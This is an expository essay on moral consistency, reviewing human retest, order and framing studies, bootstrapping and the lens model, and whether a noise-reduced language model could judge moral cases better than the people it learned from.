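# Moral consistency and noise reduction as a route to exceeding human moral judges

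## Noise, bias and the argument for a more consistent moral judge

Moral consistency, in the narrow sense that psychologists measure, is a judge's tendency to give the same verdict whenever the morally relevant facts are the same. People fall short of this because their verdicts shift with the wording of a question, the order of the cases, or the day they are asked. In other fields, of which clinical diagnosis is the classic example, a simple statistical model of a judge often predicts better than the judge, because the model applies the same rule every time. A computer program trained on human moral verdicts might likewise outdo the people who gave them. Whether it can depends partly on statistics and partly on what makes one moral verdict better than another.

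Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the study analysed the 52 who kept taking part. Their choices split 53 to 47. The average participant gave their own usual answer only about 86% of the time, so it was not unusual for someone to choose A in one session and B in another.

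Between Monday and Thursday, the researchers changed only which patient appeared on the left and the order of the listed facts. Noise is variation in judgments of the same case that no relevant difference explains. Occasion noise is the part that arises when one judge meets the same case at different times or in different states. Bias is error that points the same way on average, so averaging repeated judgments does not remove it. Suppose a patient's weight ought not to count, but our participant's distaste for obesity leads them to discount B's claim slightly every time. The average of ten answers would still include that discount.

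*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, compares judgments to shots at a target. Noise is scatter, and bias is a tight cluster in the wrong place. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is hidden, the scatter is still visible, but nobody can tell which cluster is closer to the centre. Moral judgments can mostly be seen only from the back, because ethics has no agreed criterion, meaning an independent right answer against which to score a judgment. A researcher can therefore measure how much a moral judge's decisions vary without knowing how far they are from the right answer.

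The word "noise" needs care when applied to moral judgment. Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that he mainly cared about variation between people, such as two underwriters who price the same risk differently. An insurance company wants to speak with one voice, so it plainly doesn't want that variation. But two people who disagree about the kidney may simply hold different moral views, and calling their disagreement noise assumes that one of them has made a mistake. Occasion noise is a safer notion in ethics because it refers to a person disagreeing with themselves from one occasion to another.

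### The error equation

Suppose for the moment that acts do have a correct degree of wrongness, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *t* be the right score for some act, *v* the score a judge gives on a particular day, and *m* the average of that judge's scores over many days. The day's error, *v* − *t*, splits into (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*): how far the judge strayed from their own average, plus how far that average sits from the truth. Square this and average over days. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and what remains is

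mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is *m* − *t* and noise is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Kahneman called the equation both completely trivial and extremely important, which seems right.

Suppose the right score for breaking a certain promise is 6, and a judge gives it 5 on half of all days and 9 on the other half. The judge's average score is 7, so the bias is 1. Every score is 2 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 2. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 4 = 5. A copy of this judge that gave 7 every day would have an error of 1, which is four fifths lower, without knowing anything more about ethics. But a judge who gave 9 every day would have a bias of 3 and an error of 9, which is worse than the inconsistent judge's 5.

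Removing noise is therefore certain to help only if the bias stays the same. In this example, a noise-free replacement beats the noisy judge if its bias is below √5, or about 2.2 points.

Removing noise is riskier when the choice is forced. The kidney question has only two answers, so a steady copy of the judge always gives the answer the judge gives more often. The copy is always right if the judge picks the right patient 86 times in 100, but always wrong if the judge picks the wrong patient that often, whereas the judge would still be right 14 times in 100.

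### The argument, step by step

The case for a more consistent moral judge runs as follows.

1. Human moral verdicts vary with things that do not matter.
2. A model of a human judge keeps the judge's policy, that is, the way the judge weighs the relevant facts, and drops the variation.
3. A language model that learned from human judgments is such a model, or contains one.
4. So a language model can judge better than the people it learned from.

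People sometimes change their answer when a survey asks them the same moral question again. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to controversial kidney allocation cases changed roughly 10 to 18% of the time, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with 404 people, found 6 to 20%. Why the answers change matters more than how often. Some participants in the follow-up seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by coming to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without any pattern. If a person changed their mind after thinking harder, a model that smooths over the change discards their best judgment.

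The claim that a model keeps a judge's policy and drops the variation comes from psychology. Judgmental bootstrapping fits a model to a judge's past judgments, then uses the model's output in place of the judge's. In a 1970 passage reproduced on a University of Pennsylvania lecture page, Goldberg argued that the clinician "has his days", and that boredom, fatigue and illness add random error that can only lower accuracy. In a classroom example on the same page, a judge predicts six students' final marks from two earlier marks, and a formula fitted to those predictions gives the earlier marks almost equal weight (0.50 and 0.49). On the listed figures, the formula's mean squared error is 17.6, slightly lower than the judge's 19.5. The formula also reproduces the judge's mistaken weighting, since the weights that best fit the real final marks are 0.71 and 0.33. Moral judgment has no equivalent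 of the final diagnoses and marks used to check clinical and academic predictions, and whether the result carries over without one is a large part of the dispute.

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict what people wrote, then train it further for particular tasks or kinds of answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from this second stage, called "post-training". To answer a question, the model draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If a model gives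 "wrong" a probability of 70% and "not wrong" 30%, it answers "wrong" 70% of the time at temperature 1 and about 89% of the time at temperature 0.4. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in theory it answers "wrong" every time. In practice, answers can still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load, because the number of requests a machine handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and so how it rounds them.

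Sampling at low temperature looks a lot like bootstrapping. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who answers correctly except that, with some fixed probability, they pick an answer at random. It proves that a model trained on this expert's answers will beat the expert at any low enough temperature. Suppose the expert answers at random 90% of the time. With two options they are still right 55% of the time, so the right answer is the more probable one, and a model at temperature 0 always gives it. For many experts, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that their errors be uncorrelated, in which case low temperature works like a vote. In ethics nearly everything depends on that condition, because if most people share a prejudice, their errors are correlated and the vote favors the wrong answer.

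Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued more generally that a perfectly accurate model of a person takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther." He added that doing better than the person requires a model of the person's mistakes, and he doubted that people are rational agents with a little noise on top. Turning down the temperature amounts to a crude model of mistakes, in which whatever the judge does less often is a mistake. This fits a tired clinician rather well, but it fits a slowly improving moral thinker badly, because their rarer judgments may be their better ones.

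### Whether the model itself is steady

The conclusion also requires the language model to be more consistent than its teachers, which experimenters can check directly by measuring its flip rate and noise floor. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs after a change that should not matter. The noise floor is the rate at which the verdict changes when the model gets exactly the same question again. The flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor, because a model that contradicts itself on 10% of identical questions will also change its verdict on some reworded ones, even if the rewording has no effect.

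van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, had one model rewrite them without altering the conflict, and asked four others, none newer than spring 2025, who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The floor ran from about 4% to 13% depending on the model, so they read the trivial edits as largely harmless and the retellings as a real effect.

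The floor is a bit high, because it counts every case on which three identical runs disagreed, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the usual verdict. If a model gives its less common answer to a case one time in 20, three runs will disagree about 14% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual answer only 5% of the time. A like-for-like floor would be lower, so some of that 7.5% probably comes from the trivial edits. For GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four models, the edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, compared with a floor of 3.9% even by the higher count.

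Another way is to push the noise floor towards zero. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) set its locally run models to always choose the most probable token, so that any flip in their verdicts came from the altered text. Scruffy, informal wording flipped about 12% of one Llama model's verdicts but only around 2% of a GPT model's, and newer or larger models tended to be steadier. This gives some support to the argument for a more consistent moral judge, though the models were grading text, not judging moral cases.

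A low flip rate can also result from yes-no bias, a pull towards one answer that makes a model's replies to a question and to its reverse contradict each other. A model with a strong pull towards "no" will look stable until the question is reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) attempts to separate a model's actual stance on a dilemma from such pulls, whether towards an answer's position or a particular word.

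### Better in what sense

"Judge better" can mean at least three things, and the promise-breaking example shows the difference. A verdict may be closer to the judge's own settled view, which in the example is the noisy judge's average score of 7. It may be closer to the right answer, which is 6. Or a judge may treat like cases more consistently, however high or low its scores are. The figures below are mean squared distances for the three judges in the example.

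| Judge | From the noisy judge's settled view (7) | From the right answer (6) | Between a judge's verdicts and that judge's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge (5 or 9) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Steady copy (always 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Different steady judge (always 9) | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The steady copy scores best on all three measures, which makes the argument attractive. The judge who always says 9 ties with the noisy judge on the first measure, does much worse on the second, and is flawless on the third. Two people who broke the same promise get the same verdict from that judge, so neither can complain of unequal treatment, though both can complain that the verdict is too harsh.

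Even the settled view is less certain than it appears in the table. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person's moral preferences change: the earlier one, the later one, an average, or something else. An average suits a person who keeps going back and forth. But if someone gave the kidney to A for a week, thought about it, and then gave it to B from then on, their settled view is the later answer. A record of choices alone may not distinguish these two people.

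## How much human moral judgments vary

The choice between patients A and B comes from the larger of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to be hard. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second would gain 5. The first had also waited longer and had two elderly dependents, while the second had none. Participants chose the first patient about 99% of the time.

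On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four hard pairs that actually divided participants, they departed from it 10 to 14% of the time, a narrower range than the one in the paper's abstract. These figures understate how inconsistent people are, because they count only departures from a person's usual answer, which can never exceed 50%. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves on 24% of randomly chosen pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average across participants is lower, roughly 17 to 20% for the hard pairs in the second experiment, because some participants never changed their answers. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

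Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On the question about A and B, participants spent 13.7 seconds on answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. The number of differences between the patients also mattered little, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five characteristics. People mostly wavered on close calls. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, then added up the weights to score each patient. On the hard pairs, people were less consistent when the gap between the two patients' scores was smaller (a rank correlation of 0.54). This is slightly circular, because switching on a pair also pulls its estimated scores together. Still, the pattern fits a person who applies a fixed policy with some noise. It also fits a person who is indifferent and in effect tosses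 a coin, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the result still matters to the patients.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers on the random pairs and used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small gap is misleading because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, whereas the models of one person drew on a single session each and so contain more fitting error. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated participant who always followed a fixed rule, the single-session models agreed on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the 20% disagreement between one person's sessions may therefore come from the method.

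People also contradict themselves on the dilemmas that moral philosophers use. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning the participant switched between saying the agent should act and saying the agent should not. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. The average reversal was 3.56 points out of a possible six, so these were not just small shifts by people near the midpoint. Reversal rates ranged from 8% for a transplant dilemma to 20% for one called Gas, and a little over half of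 the participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma.

Across the dilemmas, first and second ratings correlated at 0.66, close to what other researchers have found for general moral questionnaires. Rehren later compared the dilemmas with two such questionnaires in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* and found similar stability, so people's judgments about trolley dilemmas do not seem to be unusually unstable.

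Few of these reversals seem to have been changes of mind for good reasons. A change of mind should last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. Those who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 19% of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness did not change their ratings more often.

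The five-fold odds are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a group in which some people waver and others never change their answers would produce the same pattern. The group could also include a few people who changed their answers for good reasons. The larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which some participants seemed to change how they decided, suggests that such people exist. Still, most of the reversals look like occasion noise, at least for short hypothetical stories. Neither the dilemmas nor the kidney surveys show whether people waver as much over real decisions with real patients.

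### The order of cases

An order effect occurs when the order in which people see cases changes their verdict on one of them. Most of the evidence concerns two cases. In the switch case, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save them is to push one person off a bridge into the train's path. People tend to accept diverting the train and reject pushing the person.

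Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people in Göttingen five versions of the story, with a train heading for three railway workers. Half started with the push case and moved through three intermediate cases to the switch case, and the other half read them in reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether a railway employee should act. The switch case averaged 4.08 among people who read it first, 17 out of 25 of whom favoured acting. It averaged 2.68 among people who read it last, 8 out of 25 of whom favoured acting. The push case averaged 2.16 in both orders.

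The order of the cases therefore affects judgments of the switch much more than judgments of the push. Of the 20 people who began by opposing the push, 17 still opposed acting when they reached the switch. Of the 17 who began by approving the switch, 11 opposed acting by the time they reached the push, much as people do when they see the push case alone. The three intermediate cases probably made the effect larger, because each differed only a little from the one before and so gave people no obvious place to stop objecting. In an earlier two-case study that Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of people accepted the switch when it came first and 78% when it came after the push.

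The basic pattern is fairly secure because it has been replicated. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) gave the two cases to 162 people and again found that judging the push first made the switch seem less acceptable, while judging the switch first did not change judgments of the push. The effect on the switch case was *d* = 0.60, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

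Psychologists disagree about the cause. On one account, pushing a man to his death provokes a lingering revulsion that makes the switch case look worse. Another account is based on causal structure. Pulling the lever leads to the rescue and, by a separate path, to the death, whereas pushing the man leads to the rescue only through his death. People who have just judged the push case have the path from action to death in mind, and can find the same path in the switch case. People who have just judged the switch case have the path from action to rescue in mind, but in the push case that path includes the death.

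To separate the two accounts, Mihailov and colleagues replaced the victims with teacups, which arouse little emotion. They asked 311 people whether someone should break one cup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing a cup at a toy truck. Order still mattered, so order effects can occur without strong emotion. But order now affected judgments of both actions, and people rated throwing a cup more favorably if they had first judged the diversion. The causal account does not predict this, and the researchers say they cannot explain it. When they asked a different group whether the same actions broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no difference. Judgments about whether an act breaks a stated rule may be more stable than judgments about whether someone should do it.

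### Wording, and whether expertise helps

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts in different words changes people's verdicts. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. People choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people in the first version and 22% in the second.

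Most framing effects are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones.

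*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two other groups, even though comparing such cases is part of a philosopher's job. The effects appeared in trolley cases, cases about harming people versus failing to help them, and cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than one who gets home safely. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect.

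In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers do better when they slow down or know the particular cases well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley story, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

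On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, participants rated the switch case 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case like the push (*d* = 0.62). The shift was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and about as large for people who had to reflect as for people who did not. Wording had a bigger effect. In disaster problems modelled on the Asian disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they first read about deaths and 32% when they first read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

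Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, were no less affected by the order of the cases. Among ethics specialists, 26% gave the two trolley cases identical ratings when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than the one other philosophers showed, but there were too few specialists for the difference to mean much. People in the reflection group were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% did, against 54% of the others), but their answers depended on order just as much. The earlier finding about principles did not replicate, since philosophers now accepted double effect about equally often whichever case came first.

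Fifteen seconds is a short time to think, and the study cannot rule out that a month's work on a case would protect someone from these effects. A more basic objection is that the philosophers may have been reacting to a relevant difference. "200 people will be saved" might naturally mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in that version. But experts who knew the problem presumably knew that the numbers were exact. And if people read the words this way, they should have done so both times, but their preferences moved towards 50% when they met a second problem with the opposite wording.

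Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of effects and found slightly more evidence in philosophers' favor. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. Across all five, framing influenced both groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Laypeople's judgments, but not philosophers', depended on whether a story about diverting a shark ended with "the five swimmers being saved" or "the fisherman being killed". However, Wiegmann conceded in reply to a comment by Schwitzgebel that the philosophers' advantage on this scenario would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once. When the scenarios were considered individually, only the wording of the Asian disease problem clearly affected philosophers.

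Some order effects come from trying to be consistent. In the study with the forced delay, 45% of participants rated the push and the switch identically when the push came first, but only 24% did when the switch came first. Someone who condemns the push, and then condemns the switch because it looks similar, is trying to treat like cases alike, but would have judged the switch differently had they seen it first. To treat like cases alike and also give the same verdicts in either order, a judge needs a settled view on whether the two cases are alike. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1960s, yet most of those tested did not seem to have a view that stayed the same when the order changed.

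### Disgust, mood and tired judges

Moral judgments may also vary with the judge's own state, such as disgust, mood or fatigue, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for effects of a question's wording and order.

In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported four experiments in which people judged moral offences more harshly when disgusted by a bad smell, a filthy room, a disgusting memory or a revolting film clip. Psychologists took this as striking evidence that a passing feeling unrelated to the case could affect a moral judgment. In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.11, which fell to about zero (−0.01) when they corrected for publication bias. McDonald and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as showing that the effect is weaker than many moral psychologists claim.

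Taste and smell had looked like the most promising cases. In one well-known experiment, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral, and those given the bitter drink made harsher moral judgments. When a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,137 people, the bitter drink did not make judgments harsher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention a study in which the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions, which makes the effect hard to distinguish from chance.

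The most famous claim about fatigue comes from Danziger and colleagues' 2011 analysis of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after they took a break to eat. If hunger or tiredness alone caused this fall, the effect would be very large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a *d* of about 2, more than three times the effect of order on the switch case.

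Critics soon offered more ordinary explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come just before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner then used simulations to show that judges could produce much of the pattern without being tired. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals.

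Judges may well get somewhat harsher as they tire, but the parole data cannot show by how much, and the drop from 65% to zero is not a reliable estimate of the effect of hunger. Disgust probably has little or no effect on moral judgments. Doubts about the effects of fatigue, hunger and disgust don't change the retest results. People contradicted themselves when choosing between kidney patients and when rating dilemmas, and neither study traced the contradictions to mood.

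### How often a verdict reverses

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that most framing effects, including order effects, are real but don't matter much. She is answering Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that framing makes moral intuitions so unreliable that nobody is justified in trusting them without further argument. She replies that intuitions would be that unreliable only if framing were likely to change a person's verdict, which an average difference between two groups doesn't establish.

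Demaree-Cotton therefore converts each effect into a share of changed verdicts. In one experiment, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, in that order or the reverse. When the stranger came first, 88% thought that lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger, and when the friend came first, 66% did. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she concludes that a random participant had a 78% chance of giving the same answer if the order had been different. Across the studies she collected, about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

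McDonald and colleagues object that she left out many studies and that a difference between groups does not show how many individuals changed their answers. They are right about the second point. In the car example, 12% said no in one order and 34% said no in the other, so at least 22% changed their answer. The share is exactly 22% if the order only pushes people in one direction. If it pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, the changes partly cancel out in the group difference and the true share is higher. It could be as high as 46%, if the people who said no in one order were entirely different from those who said no in the other.

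Settling this requires giving both versions to the same people, but only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected did so. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. However, some people who are asked twice would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same.

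It is still useful to work out the minimum for a typical effect. Suppose that each person's leaning towards "yes" is a number, that these numbers follow a normal distribution, and that people answer "yes" when their number is above some threshold. Suppose also that the framing moves everyone's number by the same amount, *d* standard deviations. If the threshold lies halfway between the averages for the two versions, so that the case divides people evenly, the share whose verdict reverses is

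2Φ(*d*/2) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The experiment in Göttingen offers a rough check. The switch case's average moved by about 0.95 standard deviations, so the formula predicts that 37% of verdicts should reverse, and the real gap between the groups was 36 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to the effects above, and adds the result for a lopsided case in which only 10% of people say "yes" to the less favourable version.

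| Effect | *d* | Verdicts reversed, evenly divided case | Verdicts reversed, lopsided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average framing effect, corrected for publication bias (McDonald and colleagues) | 0.22 | 9% | 4% |
| Average framing effect, uncorrected (McDonald and colleagues) | 0.50 | 20% | 12% |
| Order effect on the switch case (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 0.62 | 24% | 15% |

The uncorrected average matches Demaree-Cotton's figure, with 80% of verdicts unchanged. After correction, 91% are unchanged. On this calculation, McDonald and colleagues' best estimate of the effect implies that moral intuitions are more reliable than Demaree-Cotton's figure does, although they present their results as evidence that intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. The Asian disease problem is an outlier, with a 50-point gap between the two versions, and generalising from it would greatly overestimate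 the effect of wording.

Whether 9% or 20% is reassuring depends on the purpose. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief loses its justification if the chance of error is as high as 45%, and a typical framing effect alone falls well short of that. But a much lower error rate can still be a reason to want a better judge. If a hospital found that different wording would have reversed 9% of its close decisions about kidneys, it would have good reason to fix the process.

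Framing effects add to the variation that people show anyway. In the same simple model, a retest correlation of 0.66 implies that about 27% of people will switch sides on an evenly divided case after a week, even if the wording stays the same. The dilemmas gave 25%, counting moves on to and off the midpoint as changes. Changing the wording as well raises the model's 27% only to about 28% for the corrected framing effect and 31% for the uncorrected one. An individual's judgment of a close case therefore depends more on the day they are asked than on the wording. Wording matters more for a group, because the wording of a single survey biases the result, and asking more people the same question will not remove that bias.

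Counting reversals also leaves out changes in strength. *Reliable but not home free?* (Andow, 2016) argues that moral intuitions still face a problem even if framing leaves most verdicts unchanged, because it can alter how strongly people hold them. In the retested dilemmas, about half of the ratings moved but only 14% crossed the midpoint, so a count of reversals would miss most of the changes. Such changes matter a good deal when deciding the length of a prison sentence, though little when choosing between two kidney patients.

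## Why a statistical model of a judge can outperform the judge

People who contradict themselves on close cases, as many did in the kidney and trolley studies, might judge better if they just applied their own usual standards consistently. Judgmental bootstrapping applies those standards for them. A researcher collects a judge's verdicts on many cases and records, as numbers, the cues the judge saw in each one, such as an applicant's test score and grades. A linear regression then weights the cues so that their sum comes as close as possible to the judge's verdicts. For a new case, the researcher enters the cues into this formula and uses the result, called the fitted value, in place of a verdict. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

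Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, suggests that forecasters use at least 20 cases if they invent them and more than 100 if the cases come from real life. More real cases are needed because their cues tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects by regression. He also suggests modelling five to ten experts and using about five cues. The cues should include ones that an expert would not mention, because an interviewer who thinks she is assessing job skills may also be responding to height or accent.

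Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the procedure on a task with known answers. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, had picked this task because clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended heavily on the others. If they were right, a simple weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for their judgment.

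Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of 29 cases. The gains were modest, with the average psychologist's ratings having a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and the average formula's predictions 0.31. But no psychologist beat their own formula by more than about 0.01.

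Goldberg also fitted formulas to some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Formulas fitted to half of the patients still won 86% of the comparisons, those fitted to 123 patients won 79%, and those fitted to only 86 won 72%. Eleven weights fitted to 86 noisy ratings cannot copy a judge very exactly, so the last result was an early hint that a formula might not need to be an exact copy to outperform the judge.

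### The lens model equation

Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik and treats the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes as two functions of the same cues. One regression predicts the verdicts from the cues, and another predicts the outcomes from the cues. Each regression splits what it predicts into a weighted sum of the cues and a leftover, called the residual. The judge's accuracy is then

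*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

where

- *r*ₐ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes;
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them, so it measures how far the cues can predict the truth (the *e* stands for environment);
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts them, so it measures how closely the judge sticks to a rule of this kind (the *s* stands for subject);
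- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones;
- *C* is the correlation between the two residuals.

The equation holds because a regression residual is uncorrelated with every cue. The judge's weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with the residual of the outcomes, and the weighted sum for the outcomes is uncorrelated with the judge's residual. This leaves two terms, the covariance of the weighted sums and the covariance of the residuals. If verdicts and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviations of the weighted sums are *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ, and those of the residuals are the two square roots.

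Bootstrapping keeps the judge's weighted sum and discards the residual. A linear model fits a weighted sum perfectly, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second term becomes zero, and the model's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ.

Suppose a judge weights the cues almost correctly (*G* = 0.95), the cues predict the outcome well (*R*ₑ = 0.8), the judge is only fairly consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.75), and the judge's residual is weakly related to the truth (*C* = 0.1). The first term is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.57 and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.04, so the judge scores about 0.61. The model scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. To match the model, the judge would need 0.19 from the second term, which requires a *C* of about 0.48.

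A high *C* means that the judge uses something predictive that the model leaves out. When such a judge rates a case higher than the model does, the outcome tends to be better than the cues alone would suggest. The judge may have noticed a fact that nobody recorded, or combined the recorded facts in a way that a weighted sum cannot, as when one symptom matters only if another is present.

Noise limits how high *C* can go, because the noisy part of a judge's residual doesn't correlate with anything. If the judge in the example, asked about the same cases twice, gives verdicts that correlate at 0.75, then 25% of the variance in the verdicts is noise. The formula accounts for 56% (0.75 squared), which leaves 19% that is systematic but that the formula misses. More than half of the residual is then noise. For *C* to reach 0.48, the systematic remainder would have to correlate at about 0.73 with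 everything in the outcome that the best formula misses, which is a lot to expect from intuition.

The equation uses correlations, so it ignores constant errors, which the error equation counts. Being equally too harsh on everyone does not lower a judge's *r*ₐ, but giving a cue the wrong weight does, because it lowers *G*.

### How often the conditions hold

The model wins when consistency is worth more than whatever was useful in the residual. Rearranging the equation shows that the judge wins only if

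*C* > *G* · (*R*ₑ / √(1 − *R*ₑ²)) · √((1 − *R*ₛ) / (1 + *R*ₛ))

The judge is therefore less likely to beat the model when the cues predict the outcome well and when the judge is inconsistent. In Goldberg's data the model's advantage was fairly small. The average psychologist had a *G* of 0.68, an *R*ₑ of 0.46, an *R*ₛ of 0.77 and a *C* of 0.08. With these values, the model gained 0.07 in correlation with the outcome by being perfectly consistent and lost 0.05 by leaving out the residual.

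Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical psychologist or the typical formula fitted to one psychologist's ratings. A formula fitted to the averages reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula's main effect was to discard useful information it couldn't capture. When every judge can look at every case, pooling their verdicts may work better than modelling any one of them.

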